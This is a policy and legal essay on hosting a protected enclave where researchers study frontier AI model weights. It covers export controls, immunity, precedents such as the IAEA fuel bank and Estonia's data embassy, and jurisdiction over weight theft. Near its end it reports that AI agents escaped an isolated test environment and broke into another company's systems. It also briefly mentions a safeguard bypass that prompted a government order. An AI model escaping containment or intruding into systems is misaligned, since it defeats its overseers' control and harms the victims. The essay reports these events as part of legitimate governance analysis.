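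The UN could object that its archives are inviolable wherever they are, a rule the United States has accepted. But a judge can temporarily forbid a cloud provider to tell its customer about an order for its data, so the UN might not know to object. A research body that wants to rely on this rule should therefore keep its files off machines run by the developer or by companies from the developer's home state.

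### American controls on weights at the end of 2026

The home state can also stop a model from reaching the enclave. For American developers, the rules changed several times in two years. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list, under the entry 4E091. It left out open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule also allowed the most advanced American weights to be stored abroad only under stringent security. An enclave in Geneva would have had to meet that condition, but it would have had a published standard to work towards.

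The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirm that the withdrawal removed the entry for weights. The new rule is interim, and BIS will take comments on it until 19 January 2027.

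As of early December 2026, no entry on the American control list names model weights. A company can generally send unlisted technology to the Netherlands or Switzerland without a licence. It still needs a licence for embargoed countries, organizations on the government's blacklists, and uses such as weapons of mass destruction.

The November rule restricts the hardware more than the model. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain transactions with companies headquartered in the United States. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues gave Singapore as their example of a neutral home for a shared AI facility. An American developer that kept ownership of the servers there might still qualify for the exception, but a research body that bought them itself would need a licence.

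The rule also covers data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of what BIS calls total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Studying one model might well take fewer chips, so a Chinese company's researchers could perhaps use an enclave without triggering the rule. But BIS counts linked data centres together, so an enclave that borrowed capacity from a larger site would need to check the total.

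### Eighteen days in June

The lack of an entry on the list gives less security than it seems to, because BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. These "is informed" letters take effect without public notice. The government had often used them to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security noted, but not to restrict an AI model.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It believed the government was reacting to a way around Fable's safeguards,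 but disputed that the flaw was serious. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that a further letter on 26 June allowed a list of trusted organizations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. The government ended the order on 30 June, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

The letter's legal basis was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a few named countries, yet restricted all foreign nationals. It also doubted that sending a question to a chatbot and reading the reply exports anything, since the user never sees the model's weights or source code. Congress has not settled that question, though the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would extend export controls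 to remote access.

These doubts would do little to protect an enclave, because it would exist to give researchers white-box access to model weights, not just a chatbot. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, because they are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review likewise treats access to weights as probably a transfer of technology. The government's legal case would therefore be stronger against an enclave than it was against Anthropic's public service.

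If an enclave had been running Mythos 5 in Geneva that month, the order would not have allowed American officers to enter the building. But it bound Anthropic, which would have had to do everything it could under the contract to end the access. A careful developer would want to hold the encryption key to the copy, but its government could then order it to withhold the key. In that case, the research body could keep the model running only until someone restarted the machines. The parties could split the key so that locking the model required both of them, but this would weaken the developer's protection against the research body, and the developer's home state might refuse to let the weights leave on those terms.

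### Showing as exporting

Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to the country of the foreigner's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. A scientist born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen is therefore treated as Canadian. The rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents (green card holders), so a Korean with a green card could read technical files that a Korean colleague on a work visa could not.

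The rule applies when someone "releases" the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, nor is the mere possibility of access, because the technology has to become known to the foreigner. In an enclave, whether a release occurs would depend on what the terminal lets a researcher do. A researcher who only puts questions to the model resembles an ordinary customer, while one who prints a layer of weights on the screen has probably received technology. Most interpretability work falls between these cases, since a chart of a model's internal values as it processes a sentence reveals something about how the model works, but not enough to rebuild it. A developer's lawyers would probably treat anything beyond questions and answers as a release, because the penalties for guessing wrong are severe.

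The rule has little to apply to at present because there is no entry for weights. A letter like the one in June would change that within hours, and moving the enclave abroad would not help. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a third country's national in Geneva as a re-export to that person's country. The letter of 26 June expressly waived licences for both kinds of transfer. The rules also treat an international organization as a foreign person, so the research body would need permission to receive controlled technology even if its office were in New York.

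There is a precedent for solving this in advance. American export rules contain a standing exception for equipment that the International Atomic Energy Agency needs for its nuclear inspections, and a similar one for the chemical weapons inspectors in The Hague. An exporter that meets the conditions need not apply for a licence each time. The home state could write such an exception for an enclave, listing the models, sites and nationalities it covered, and promise to give notice before suspending it. Because the home state would be granting the exception under its own law, an agreement with the host could not replace it.

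### Are borrowed weights anybody's archives?

The developer would still own the weights in the enclave, so their protection would depend on the wording of two clauses in the UN Convention of 1946. One protects the organization's "property and assets" from search and seizure wherever they are and whoever holds them. On an ordinary reading, weights on loan would not be UN property, even while the UN holds them. The archives clause fits better, because it covers documents the UN holds but does not own.

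The American statute on international organizations makes "the archives of international organizations" inviolable but does not mention documents that they hold for others. The research body could argue that a model it is studying is part of its working files. A creditor of the developer could answer that keeping a company's product on the organization's premises doesn't make it part of the organization's archives, and the plain words of the statute favour the creditor.

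In *Bancoult (No 3)* (2018), the UK Supreme Court let former residents of the Chagos Islands rely on an American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks had published. The British government had objected that the cable belonged to the archives of the US embassy in London. The court rejected the objection because the cable had gone to many recipients, nobody had shown that the leaked copy came from the embassy, and the cable was already public. On this reasoning, the law protects a particular copy under the mission's control, and the same text elsewhere may have no protection.

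A developer that lends its weights may own the servers, post its own engineers in the machine room and keep the key, but the more control it has, the harder it is to say that the research body holds the weights. English law also makes it difficult to say that anyone holds a computer file. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014) the Court of Appeal decided that a company managing a publisher's database could not keep the data as security for an unpaid bill, because the law did not recognize possession of something intangible. A court might avoid this problem by asking who possesses the disks instead. But if the developer owns the disks and alone can unlock them, the research body's claim would rest mainly on their being in its building.

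Inviolability for the enclave's copy of the weights also does not protect the original. The developer has the same weights at its headquarters, where its home state can order it to produce them, so hardly anyone needs to go to court for the copy in Geneva. Protection matters more for the researchers' notes, which may exist nowhere else, but they lose it when they are shared with outsiders. In the 1980s, in litigation over the collapsed International Tin Council, the House of Lords decided that documents the Council had properly given to outsiders were no longer protected as its archives. A research body that sent draft findings to ten member governments would have to assume that a court could obtain them from at least one.

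An enclave agreement can settle most of this with a clause that treats any model lent to the organization, in whatever form, as part of the organization's archives until it is returned, regardless of who owns the machines or holds the key. The developer would still need its own right to get the copy back. The clause would bind only the states that accepted it, and the developer's home state should be among them.

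### When the host keeps its word

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), written from an American point of view with funding from Google's charitable arm, sets out the risks of putting advanced AI computing abroad. It covers theft by spies and insiders, legal orders from the host state, dependence on the host, and physical attack. Of these, inviolability directly protects only against the host's legal orders. The paper is mainly about very large data centres for training, but its warning also covers computing for research on new models, which is the work an enclave would do.

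A host can fully comply with its agreement and still have leverage over an enclave, because expensive machines, trained staff and a settled community of researchers are slow to move. The government can use that leverage in an unrelated dispute. An enclave would be far easier to move than a data centre that draws as much power as a city, but it would still have to rebuild its secure rooms and obtain new permissions, and its visiting scientists would be idle in the meantime.

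A treaty offers the least protection against physical attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from its fire-suppression systems. Brookings observes that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a data centre's safety. This risk is a reason to avoid the Gulf, whatever money and electricity it offers, and to put a small enclave inside a larger building, where it is hard to single out.

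Brookings suggests asking which assets and workloads can safely go to which countries, and under what conditions, rather than whether to build abroad at all. A developer could apply this to an enclave by sending last year's model, which is enough for much research, to The Hague and keeping this year's in California. A foreign government worried about the newer model would still have to send its scientists to California, on terms the developer and its home state set.

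## Can a protected room be placed inside someone else's site?

A government that sends its scientists to California might still negotiate a room for them on the developer's campus that belongs to their own institution and that neither the company nor the police may enter at will. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the World Health Organization and the Estonian government have all put something valuable inside a site that someone else runs, and their arrangements differ in ways that matter for an enclave.

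### Uranium in a Kazakh factory

The Ulba Metallurgical Plant makes nuclear fuel materials in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. A separate store on its site holds 90 tonnes of the IAEA's low-enriched uranium, the main ingredient of reactor fuel, in 60 steel cylinders. A country can ask for some if exceptional circumstances cut off its supply and it cannot find any elsewhere.

The IAEA's board decided to create this reserve in December 2010. Ulba became the proposed site in 2012. World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement* mentions reports from February 2013 that earthquake risk and local opposition had ruled it out, but the project went ahead there. Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed a host-state agreement in August 2015. It came into force in January 2017, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019. According to the IAEA, the legal framework also includes a technical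 agreement with the energy ministry and a contract with the plant. Moving the uranium required further agreements with China, Russia and transport companies (IAEA 2019).

The host-state agreement, published in French as the IAEA's *Accord entre l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017), makes the uranium inviolable even though it is stored inside a working factory. Kazakhstan provides the store for the IAEA's exclusive use, at a rent of one euro a year, and pays for its electricity, heating and staff. Nobody may access the uranium without the IAEA director general's consent, except for Kazakh safety inspections, the plant's own contracted work, and emergencies or threatened emergencies that need immediate action. The plant must record every such entry and report it promptly. The IAEA's staff may visit at any time, subject to safety and security rules, though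 Kazakhstan can insist on escorting them. The IAEA can also put its own locks and seals on its property.

Plant workers and state inspectors regularly enter the inviolable premises at Ulba, but only for purposes that the IAEA accepted in advance, and they leave a record. An enclave on a developer's campus would need much the same rule, because the company's engineers would have to repair the cooling and the fire service would have to check the alarms.

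The agreement also places the uranium and the reserve under the IAEA's control and in its legal possession, although another organization runs the building. It defines IAEA property to include assets that the agency only holds or administers. Older treaties, such as the United Nations Convention of 1946, leave it uncertain how they apply to borrowed property. An enclave treaty that used the agreement's wording would cover a developer's weights far more clearly.

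Kazakh law applies to the reserve unless the agreement provides otherwise, and Kazakh authorities are responsible for safety and security. But Kazakhstan must apply the IAEA's safety requirements and security recommendations, changing its laws if necessary. The IAEA may send review teams and install equipment to detect theft or sabotage, but this does not make it responsible for security. Day to day, the plant has the main responsibility for safety and security, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, an article in the IAEA's magazine. Kazakh police protect the perimeter.

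Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) reports that a September 2025 review by three IAEA staff and three outside experts found that the plant had taken all necessary safety measures, and made some recommendations. But the Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* cites the plant as saying that no country had asked for any uranium since the reserve opened in December 2019. So there is no evidence yet of how the arrangement would work if a country that Kazakhstan or its neighbours disliked wanted a delivery.

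The agreement lasts ten years and renews for another ten unless one side gives at least a year's notice. The first term ends in January 2027, so notice was due by January 2026, and there is no public sign that either side gave it. The Astana Times' *Tokayev, IAEA Chief Deepen Nuclear Cooperation Amid Kazakhstan's Atomic Energy Push* (2026) reported that Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed a plan in May 2026 to cooperate on nuclear energy up to 2036. Either side can also end the agreement a year after notifying the other of a serious breach. Kazakhstan pays for moving the uranium abroad if it is at fault, and the IAEA pays if the agreement simply expires. The clauses needed for an orderly closure stay in force until the closure is complete.

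### The inspectors' laboratory at Rokkasho

At Ulba the guest owns what is inside, but at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, inspectors study material that belongs to the site's operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, which is closer to what an enclave would do. The company has built a plant there to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Plutonium can be made into bombs, so inspectors have to take many samples and check them against the company's accounts. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai, 2023), written by three company employees, explains that inspectors analyse the samples on site because a working plant would produce too many to prepare and ship elsewhere in time.

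Japan and the IAEA have run the laboratory together since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. The Japanese inspectors come from the Nuclear Material Control Center, a foundation that the state designated for this work in 1999 and that acts on the regulator's written instructions. They inspect at the same time as the IAEA's inspectors and share measuring instruments, cameras and seals with them. The center's *International Cooperation* also lists a "three-comparison" of laboratory results, presumably the company's, Japan's and the IAEA's.

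An enclave could make the same comparison. If the developer and the research body ran the same experiment separately and got the same result, the developer could hardly dismiss a worrying finding as a visitor's mistake. Sharing equipment would be riskier, since each side would have to be sure that the other had not altered it.

Kikuchi and colleagues planned to use the company's own laboratory if an emergency closed theirs. The company's laboratory was designed to help it control its process and keep its accounts, so inspectors would need ways to verify that the samples and analysis were genuine. Enclave researchers who lost their room would face the same problem if they moved to the developer's terminals, so the contract should specify whether work stops or continues on those terminals, and how anyone would check the results.

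The laboratory is largely untested at full production, because the plant processed used fuel only in trial runs from 2006 to 2008 and has not begun commercial operation. In August 2024 its owner postponed completion for the 27th time. It is also hard to establish from public sources who owns the laboratory or what would happen to it if Japan and the IAEA fell out.

Europe offers some evidence on that last question. The European Commission has run similar laboratories at Sellafield in England and La Hague in France for at least ten years, according to CORDIS, its research information service. Britain later left Euratom, the treaty organization under which the Commission carries out inspections. Under the withdrawal agreement, Britain took ownership of the Commission's inspection equipment in Britain at the end of 2020 and agreed to pay for it. That arrangement is sensible for cameras and seals,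 but an enclave's logs would have to be exempt, because their value depends on certain parties not having read them.

### Virus samples at Spiez

In May 2021 the World Health Organization and Switzerland agreed to set up the first WHO BioHub at Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Countries can voluntarily send samples of dangerous viruses to the laboratory, which stores and sequences them and prepares them for distribution to researchers elsewhere. The BioHub began with variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Countries that provide samples and laboratories that receive them sign different standard agreements.

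The building, the guards and the staff are Swiss, and Swiss biosafety law applies. The WHO contributes its name and the rules for sharing, which may reassure a government that would hesitate to send a virus to Switzerland alone. A research body with little money could start an enclave in the same way, by writing the access rules for a room that a national institute already runs. But the founding document is a memorandum of understanding, which normally commits governments politically without binding them in law. If Switzerland wanted to end the arrangement, the WHO would probably be in a weaker legal position than the IAEA is at Ulba.

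The WHO's name doesn't deter spies either. The Russian officers whom the Dutch caught outside the OPCW in April 2018 had train tickets to Switzerland. Dutch officials said they planned to go on to the laboratory at Spiez, which analyses samples for the OPCW and where the WHO's BioHub opened three years later. Intelligence services stopped them before they got there.

### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

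Estonia runs much of its government online, and a wave of cyberattacks in 2007 showed how much it could lose. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of important government records there, in what both countries call a data embassy. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) lists the land, population and business registers and the state gazette among them. Estonia owns the servers, which are in the village of Betzdorf, in a data centre with the top rating for surviving equipment failures. If Estonia lost its systems at home, for example in an invasion, it could restore the records from these copies.

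Estonia and Luxembourg needed a treaty because a rack of servers has no ambassador or diplomats, so it is not an embassy in the ordinary sense. Their agreement borrows the idea of inviolability from the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations and applies it to the space and the data, so Luxembourg's officials must stay out unless Estonia consents. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Of the four precedents, Estonia's is physically the closest to an enclave, because it protects computers in a rented part of someone else's building. There is no public sign that Estonia has ever had to run its government from Betzdorf, or that Luxembourg has tried to enter.

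Other countries want to offer the same service by statute. A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign jurisdictions apply their own law to designated cloud systems in Bahrain, with approval for each provider. Saudi Arabia went further in April 2025 with a draft Global AI Hub Law. In a "private" hub, only the guest country's law would apply. In an "extended" hub, an operator would run services under the guest country's law for itself or its users. In a "virtual" hub, a service provider would process foreign customers' data under the law of a state the customer designates. The consultation closed in May 2025, and ComplexDiscovery still described the law as a draft a year later. India has offered since 2023 to host data embassies in GIFT City, a financial zone in Gujarat.

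These statutes would suit a research body badly. They replace the host's law with another country's, but an international organization has no criminal code or contract law of its own. An enclave in a Saudi private hub would have to adopt some member's law, probably that of the developer's home state, and the other members would gain little from locating it abroad. A legislature can also amend a statute on its own, whereas changing a treaty requires both sides to agree.

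In May 2026, the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published a framework for negotiating such arrangements. According to ComplexDiscovery, it calls for written plans for moving out and a log of every request by the host state or an outsider to see the data, which an independent body such as a joint commission could review. The framework is not binding, but its proposal for a joint commission is useful for an enclave.

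| | Ulba | Rokkasho | Spiez | Betzdorf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the building? | Kazakhstan, on the plant's site | On the plant's site; ownership unclear | Switzerland | A data centre in Luxembourg |
| Who guards it? | The plant and Kazakh police | The plant's operator guards the site | Switzerland | The data centre; Luxembourg's police outside |
| Whose property is inside? | The IAEA's uranium | The company's samples, the inspectors' instruments | Virus samples from many countries | Estonia's servers and data |
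| Whose safety law applies? | Kazakhstan's, in line with IAEA standards | Japan's | Switzerland's | Luxembourg's |
| What happens at the end? | Orderly closure; the cost depends on fault | No published terms found | No published terms found | Estonia still has its original records |

### A room on the developer's campus

If an American developer offered a research body a room on its San Francisco campus, the research body should ask for a lease. Unlike a visitor's permission, a lease gives a tenant the right to occupy the room and, within limits, to keep the landlord out. The lease would have to cover the corridor, the lifts and the power supply, because the company could otherwise lock the door leading to the room or cut off its power. The Ulba agreement deals with this by giving IAEA staff access to every part of the site they need for the reserve.

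The research body would own the room, the logs and the researchers' notes, and the developer would still own the weights. The cheapest design would leave the weights in the developer's own data centre and run a cable to terminals in the room. But then the developer's servers would process every experiment and could record which parts of the model the researchers were examining. A court could then demand those records from the developer.

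A better design would put the servers inside the room, in a locked cage. The developer would hold the key to the cage and the research body the key to the room, so neither could reach the machines alone. The logs would go to a recorder that the research body owned. Company engineers would come in for repairs with an escort, and the logs would record the times of their visits. Hardware enclaves would add protection if someone broke into the cage. After a suspected leak, the developer would need to see the logs, and a joint commission could decide which parts to release.

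This would take at least seven agreements, and some of them depend on others.

| Agreement | Between | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Founding treaty | The research body's member states | Legal personality, council, budget |
| Host-state agreement | Research body and host state | Inviolability, visas, emergencies, closure |
| Lease | Research body and developer, or the developer's landlord | Room, access route, power, cooling |
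| Model agreement | Research body and developer | Versions, keys, publication, return of weights |
| Site undertaking | Host state and developer | Non-interference, and continuity if the developer fails |
| Export permission | Home state and developer | Models, sites and nationalities allowed |
| Researcher's undertaking | Research body, researcher and her employer | Confidentiality and discipline |

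The lease and the model agreement should be separate, so that the research body does not lose its room in a dispute over one model. They should also end at different times. If the developer withdrew its newest model, researchers could continue with an older one during the legal dispute.

The site undertaking would be the hardest to get. Kazakhstan promised the IAEA that the plant would always have a licensed operator and that someone would meet the plant's obligations if it could not. This was fairly easy to promise because the state controls Kazatomprom, which owns most of the plant. The US government does not own OpenAI or Anthropic, so it would need a contract with the company, or a statute, before it could promise that the site would keep running. If the developer went bankrupt, American law would generally let a tenant stay for the rest of its lease, but the weights might go to a buyer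 who had never agreed to let anyone study them. The model agreement should therefore require the developer to make any buyer accept the agreement's terms.

Consulates and UN offices often rent floors in commercial towers, so inviolable rooms in ordinary buildings are not new. But if the room were on the premises of a company that prosecutors might investigate, they would object that the company could hide documents there, where the police could not enter. The Ulba agreement allows the store to be used only for operating the reserve. An enclave's agreement should likewise forbid the developer to keep anything in the room except the model and the machines and documentation needed to study it, and should let the research body show the host an inventory.

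If the room were in San Francisco, the United States would both sign the host-state agreement and issue the export permission, so it could still block the next model. A room at the developer's office in London or Zurich would divide these powers between two governments, but the developer would have to send its weights abroad and find more people to guard them.

### A theft that leaves nothing missing

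The IAEA can check its reserve at Ulba by counting the 60 cylinders. Each contains about a tonne and a half of uranium, and a missing one would leave a gap on the floor. Checking is harder at Rokkasho, because nobody can measure plutonium exactly in a large plant, and a small theft could be smaller than the measurement error. Even so, every gram a thief took would reduce the amount left. If police carried off Estonia's servers in Betzdorf, technicians in Tallinn would notice within minutes that the machines had stopped responding.

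Copying a model's weights leaves the file unchanged, so a hash, which detects changes to a file, wouldn't reveal the theft. An enclave therefore can't rely on the inventories and seals that work for uranium, and has to monitor what leaves the room. The developer could also make tiny changes to the weights it supplies, so that a leaked file could be traced to a particular copy. That would help show whether the leak came from the enclave, but only after someone had found the stolen file.

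Virus samples are a closer match, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a trace that nobody would miss. But the BioHub exists to send its samples to other laboratories and has to make sure the right people receive them, whereas an enclave has to keep its material from getting out.

The hosts in these precedents also had little reason to steal. Kazakhstan is the world's largest producer of uranium, Luxembourg has no obvious use for Estonia's land register, and Estonia's state gazette is already public. The hosts' good conduct is weak evidence of how a host would behave if its intelligence service badly wanted the model in the room. It is no evidence of how a landlord such as the developer would behave, since the developer would have its own reasons to want the researchers' notes.

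It helps the enclave that an AI model can lose its lead within a year, while uranium stays useful for decades. If the parties copied Ulba's one-year notice for a breach, the secret might have lost much of its value by the time the enclave closed.

Closing the room would still be harder in one respect. When uranium leaves Ulba by train and arrives somewhere else, both sides know where it is, but a developer that got its servers back couldn't be sure that no copy of the weights remained in the room. It might demand to search or destroy every storage device there, including the recorder with the logs and the drives with the researchers' notes, which the host-state agreement would make inviolable. To prevent that dispute, the parties would need to connect the recorder through a one-way link too slow to carry a useful part of the weights when they built the room, and let both sides inspect it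 before the first model arrived.

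## Which state's law governs a breach?

A network link too slow to carry the model's weights would stop a researcher from sending them out that way, but the researcher might still get them out on a storage card that the guards missed or with an engineer's help. Police and prosecutors from several countries could then want to take the case. The same could happen if the model itself got out and attacked someone, as AI agents did several times in 2026.

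### A researcher copies the weights

Suppose a Korean scientist who works for the research body copies the weights of an American developer's model. Whether the enclave is in the developer's London office, a British government laboratory, or an international organization's building in The Hague, the host state can prosecute her because she did the copying on its territory. Korea can too, because its criminal code applies to Koreans wherever they commit a crime. The United States will want to prosecute her because the victim is American, though its law may not cover what she did.

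Only the host state's police can arrest her before she leaves. Any other state has to ask for extradition, the surrender of a suspect for trial. Korea's treaty with the United States lets each country refuse to surrender its own nationals, so if she got home before anyone noticed, American prosecutors might have to leave the trial to Korea. She might well have time to get there, because copying leaves the original in place.

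At the London office, British police could search the room with a warrant, and the developer could send its logs to the FBI the same afternoon because it owns them. FBI agents would need British consent to question witnesses there. English law covers this kind of copying well, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 treats copying data as a form of access. A researcher who may experiment on the weights but knows she may not copy them commits an offence if she copies them. Similarly, in 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an American Express employee in Florida had unauthorized access when she opened customer accounts not assigned to her, although her job involved accounts of that kind. The decision let the United States pursue the extradition of a man in Britain whom it accused of using the details for fraud.

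American hacking law is narrower. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a Georgia police sergeant did not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, when he took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court reasoned that he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. The scientist's copying could therefore be a hacking offence in London but not in San Francisco, where prosecutors would rely on trade-secret law.

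A British judge can also refuse extradition if much of the conduct took place in Britain and a trial there would better serve justice. In 2018 the High Court refused to extradite Lauri Love to the United States, partly for this reason and partly because of his health. Love, an Englishman, was accused of hacking American government agencies from his home.

A staff member's immunity would depend more on her employer than on the building. If the research body were an international organization and Britain had given its staff functional immunity, she would keep that immunity inside the developer's office. If the body were a private foundation with no special status, she would have none.

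The same police and criminal law would apply at the British government laboratory. The trade-secret offence in the National Security Act 2023 covers both British sites, but an international research body does not appear to be a "foreign power" under the Act, so her job alone would not meet the test. Prosecutors would have to connect the theft to a government such as Korea's and would need the Attorney General's consent.

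A government can also affect a spying trial in less formal ways. In September 2025 British prosecutors dropped charges against two men accused of spying for China, which both men denied. The director of public prosecutions said the government had not supplied evidence that China was a threat to national security at the time of the alleged spying. The men were charged under an older law that required the foreign state to be an enemy, which the 2023 Act does not. But a developer whose model leaked from a state laboratory would still depend on the state to prove the case, and the evidence might embarrass the state's own guards.

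### When the thief has immunity

In The Hague, Dutch police could not search the building without the organization's consent. They could arrest the scientist in the street, unless her rank gave her diplomatic status. Functional immunity should not protect her, because stealing is not an official act.

In 1978 the FBI arrested two Soviet employees of the UN secretariat, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, for buying secrets about anti-submarine warfare from a naval officer who was secretly working with investigators. A federal judge in New Jersey decided that spying was not part of their UN duties, so functional immunity didn't cover it. Each man received a 50-year sentence. A third man, an attaché at the Soviet mission, had diplomatic immunity and went home. The United States exchanged Enger and Chernyayev for five Soviet dissidents the following year.

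The Dutch prosecutor would still probably need to ask the organization for its view first. Under UN staff regulations, only the Secretary-General can decide whether an employee has immunity and whether to lift it. As in the Cumaraswamy case, national judges would have to presume that he was right. If he found that the scientist had copied the files for a legitimate experiment, the developer would face a long dispute over immunity.

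International organizations can respond quickly to a request to lift immunity when they want to. In September 2005 American prosecutors asked Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, to lift the immunity of Vladimir Kuznetsov, a Russian who chaired a UN budget committee. Annan agreed, the FBI arrested Kuznetsov, and a jury later convicted him of conspiracy to launder money. An enclave agreement could give the organization two days to claim that an act was official, and let prosecutors proceed if it didn't respond in time.

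Dutch law might then create a different obstacle, because extradition from the Netherlands to the United States generally requires an offence that carries more than one year in prison in both countries. Under Dutch law, copying private data from a computer without permission carries up to one year, while breaking into the computer and copying the data carries up to four. Whether an American court tried the scientist could therefore depend on whether she had broken into the computer or misused a terminal that was open to her. A Dutch espionage law of 2025 carries longer sentences, but prosecutors would have to show that she worked for a foreign power.

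If the Dutch tried her first, the United States could not normally have her extradited from the Netherlands for the same act. A developer that wanted an American trial would therefore have to say so early.

### How far the Economic Espionage Act reaches

Under the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government, or a body it controls, carries up to 15 years in prison. Stealing one for the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner, knowing that this will injure the owner, carries up to ten. Well-guarded model weights would qualify as trade secrets, as they would in Britain.

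The Act applies abroad to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and to anyone else if someone commits "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. It would therefore cover a Korean scientist with a green card even in The Hague, although the card would exempt her from the deemed-export rule. Without a green card, she would fall outside the Act if she worked alone and carried the files straight to Seoul.

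A small link to the United States might be enough to bring her under US law, such as an email to a buyer in Texas or an American accomplice who booked her flight. The enclave's design matters too. If her terminal in The Hague sent commands to the developer's servers in California, prosecutors could argue that the theft took place partly there. If the servers were in The Hague, prosecutors would need another link.

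In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), a federal appeals court in Chicago applied the Act to a civil suit over copying that took place in Malaysia. Engineers at Motorola's office there had downloaded thousands of its documents and taken them to Hytera, a Chinese radio maker. The engineers and most of Hytera's sales were also foreign, but the court decided that Motorola could claim for sales worldwide because Hytera had promoted the resulting radios at American trade shows. On that reasoning, a foreign company that used stolen weights and then advertised its chatbot at an American trade show would probably expose itself to American law, even if the scientist who took the weights did not.

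The United States also needs another country to hand over the defendant. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, tried to obtain jet-engine secrets from GE Aviation, an American manufacturer. When he travelled to Belgium in April 2018 to meet one of the company's engineers, Belgian police arrested him at the FBI's request. Belgium extradited him that October, and a court in Ohio later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024. He would probably never have stood trial if he had stayed in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

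The scientist can agree by contract that the developer may sue her in California, but a contract can't give the United States criminal jurisdiction over her. Only a change in American law could do that, though a treaty could require Congress to make the change.

### Which contract and trade-secret law applies

Before entering the enclave, the scientist would have signed a confidentiality agreement, and courts in Britain and the EU normally apply the law such a contract names. The developer would probably want California law, and the research body the law of a neutral country. As an employee of an international organization, she would usually be subject to its staff rules and internal tribunal instead of national labour law. The tribunal could uphold her dismissal but could not imprison her.

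A trade-secret claim doesn't need a contract, and EU courts generally decide it under the law of the country where the direct damage occurred. The developer might argue that this was California, where it lost business. But European judges usually give little weight to financial losses that follow from an earlier event elsewhere, so a Dutch court would more likely look to The Hague, where the file was taken. The court could instead apply the law governing the confidentiality undertaking if the claim were closely connected to that undertaking. Naming the same law for contract and trade-secret claims in the agreement would avoid much of this dispute.

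American and European laws differ most when a researcher leaks a secret because she believes it is right. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, a person who reveals a secret to expose wrongdoing has a defence if she acted to protect the general public interest. The American defence protects someone who reports a suspected crime in confidence to an official or a lawyer, or in a sealed court filing. A researcher who published a developer's hidden test results in a newspaper might therefore win her case in The Hague and lose it in San Francisco. Unless she had meant to help a foreign government, she would be less likely to face charges under the Economic Espionage Act, because she would not have sought to benefit anyone economically.

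### When the model is the intruder

Legislators wrote hacking laws with human offenders in mind. The Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention of 2001, which the United States, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands have all joined, requires its members to punish unauthorized access "when committed intentionally". If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and no person wanted it to, a prosecutor may find no one who had the necessary intent.

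Territory is less of a problem, because a state can usually prosecute an act that has effects on its soil. In the classic case, the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that Turkey could do so, because the harm had occurred on a Turkish ship, which it treated as Turkish territory.

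The authorities that responded to the incidents of 2026 mostly relied on powers other than hacking law.

OpenAI's agents tried to leave an isolated test environment around 9 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World, *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*. Someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI realized its agents were responsible. The two companies first spoke about the attack around 20 July. The FBI declined to comment, and there is no public sign that federal prosecutors have charged anyone.

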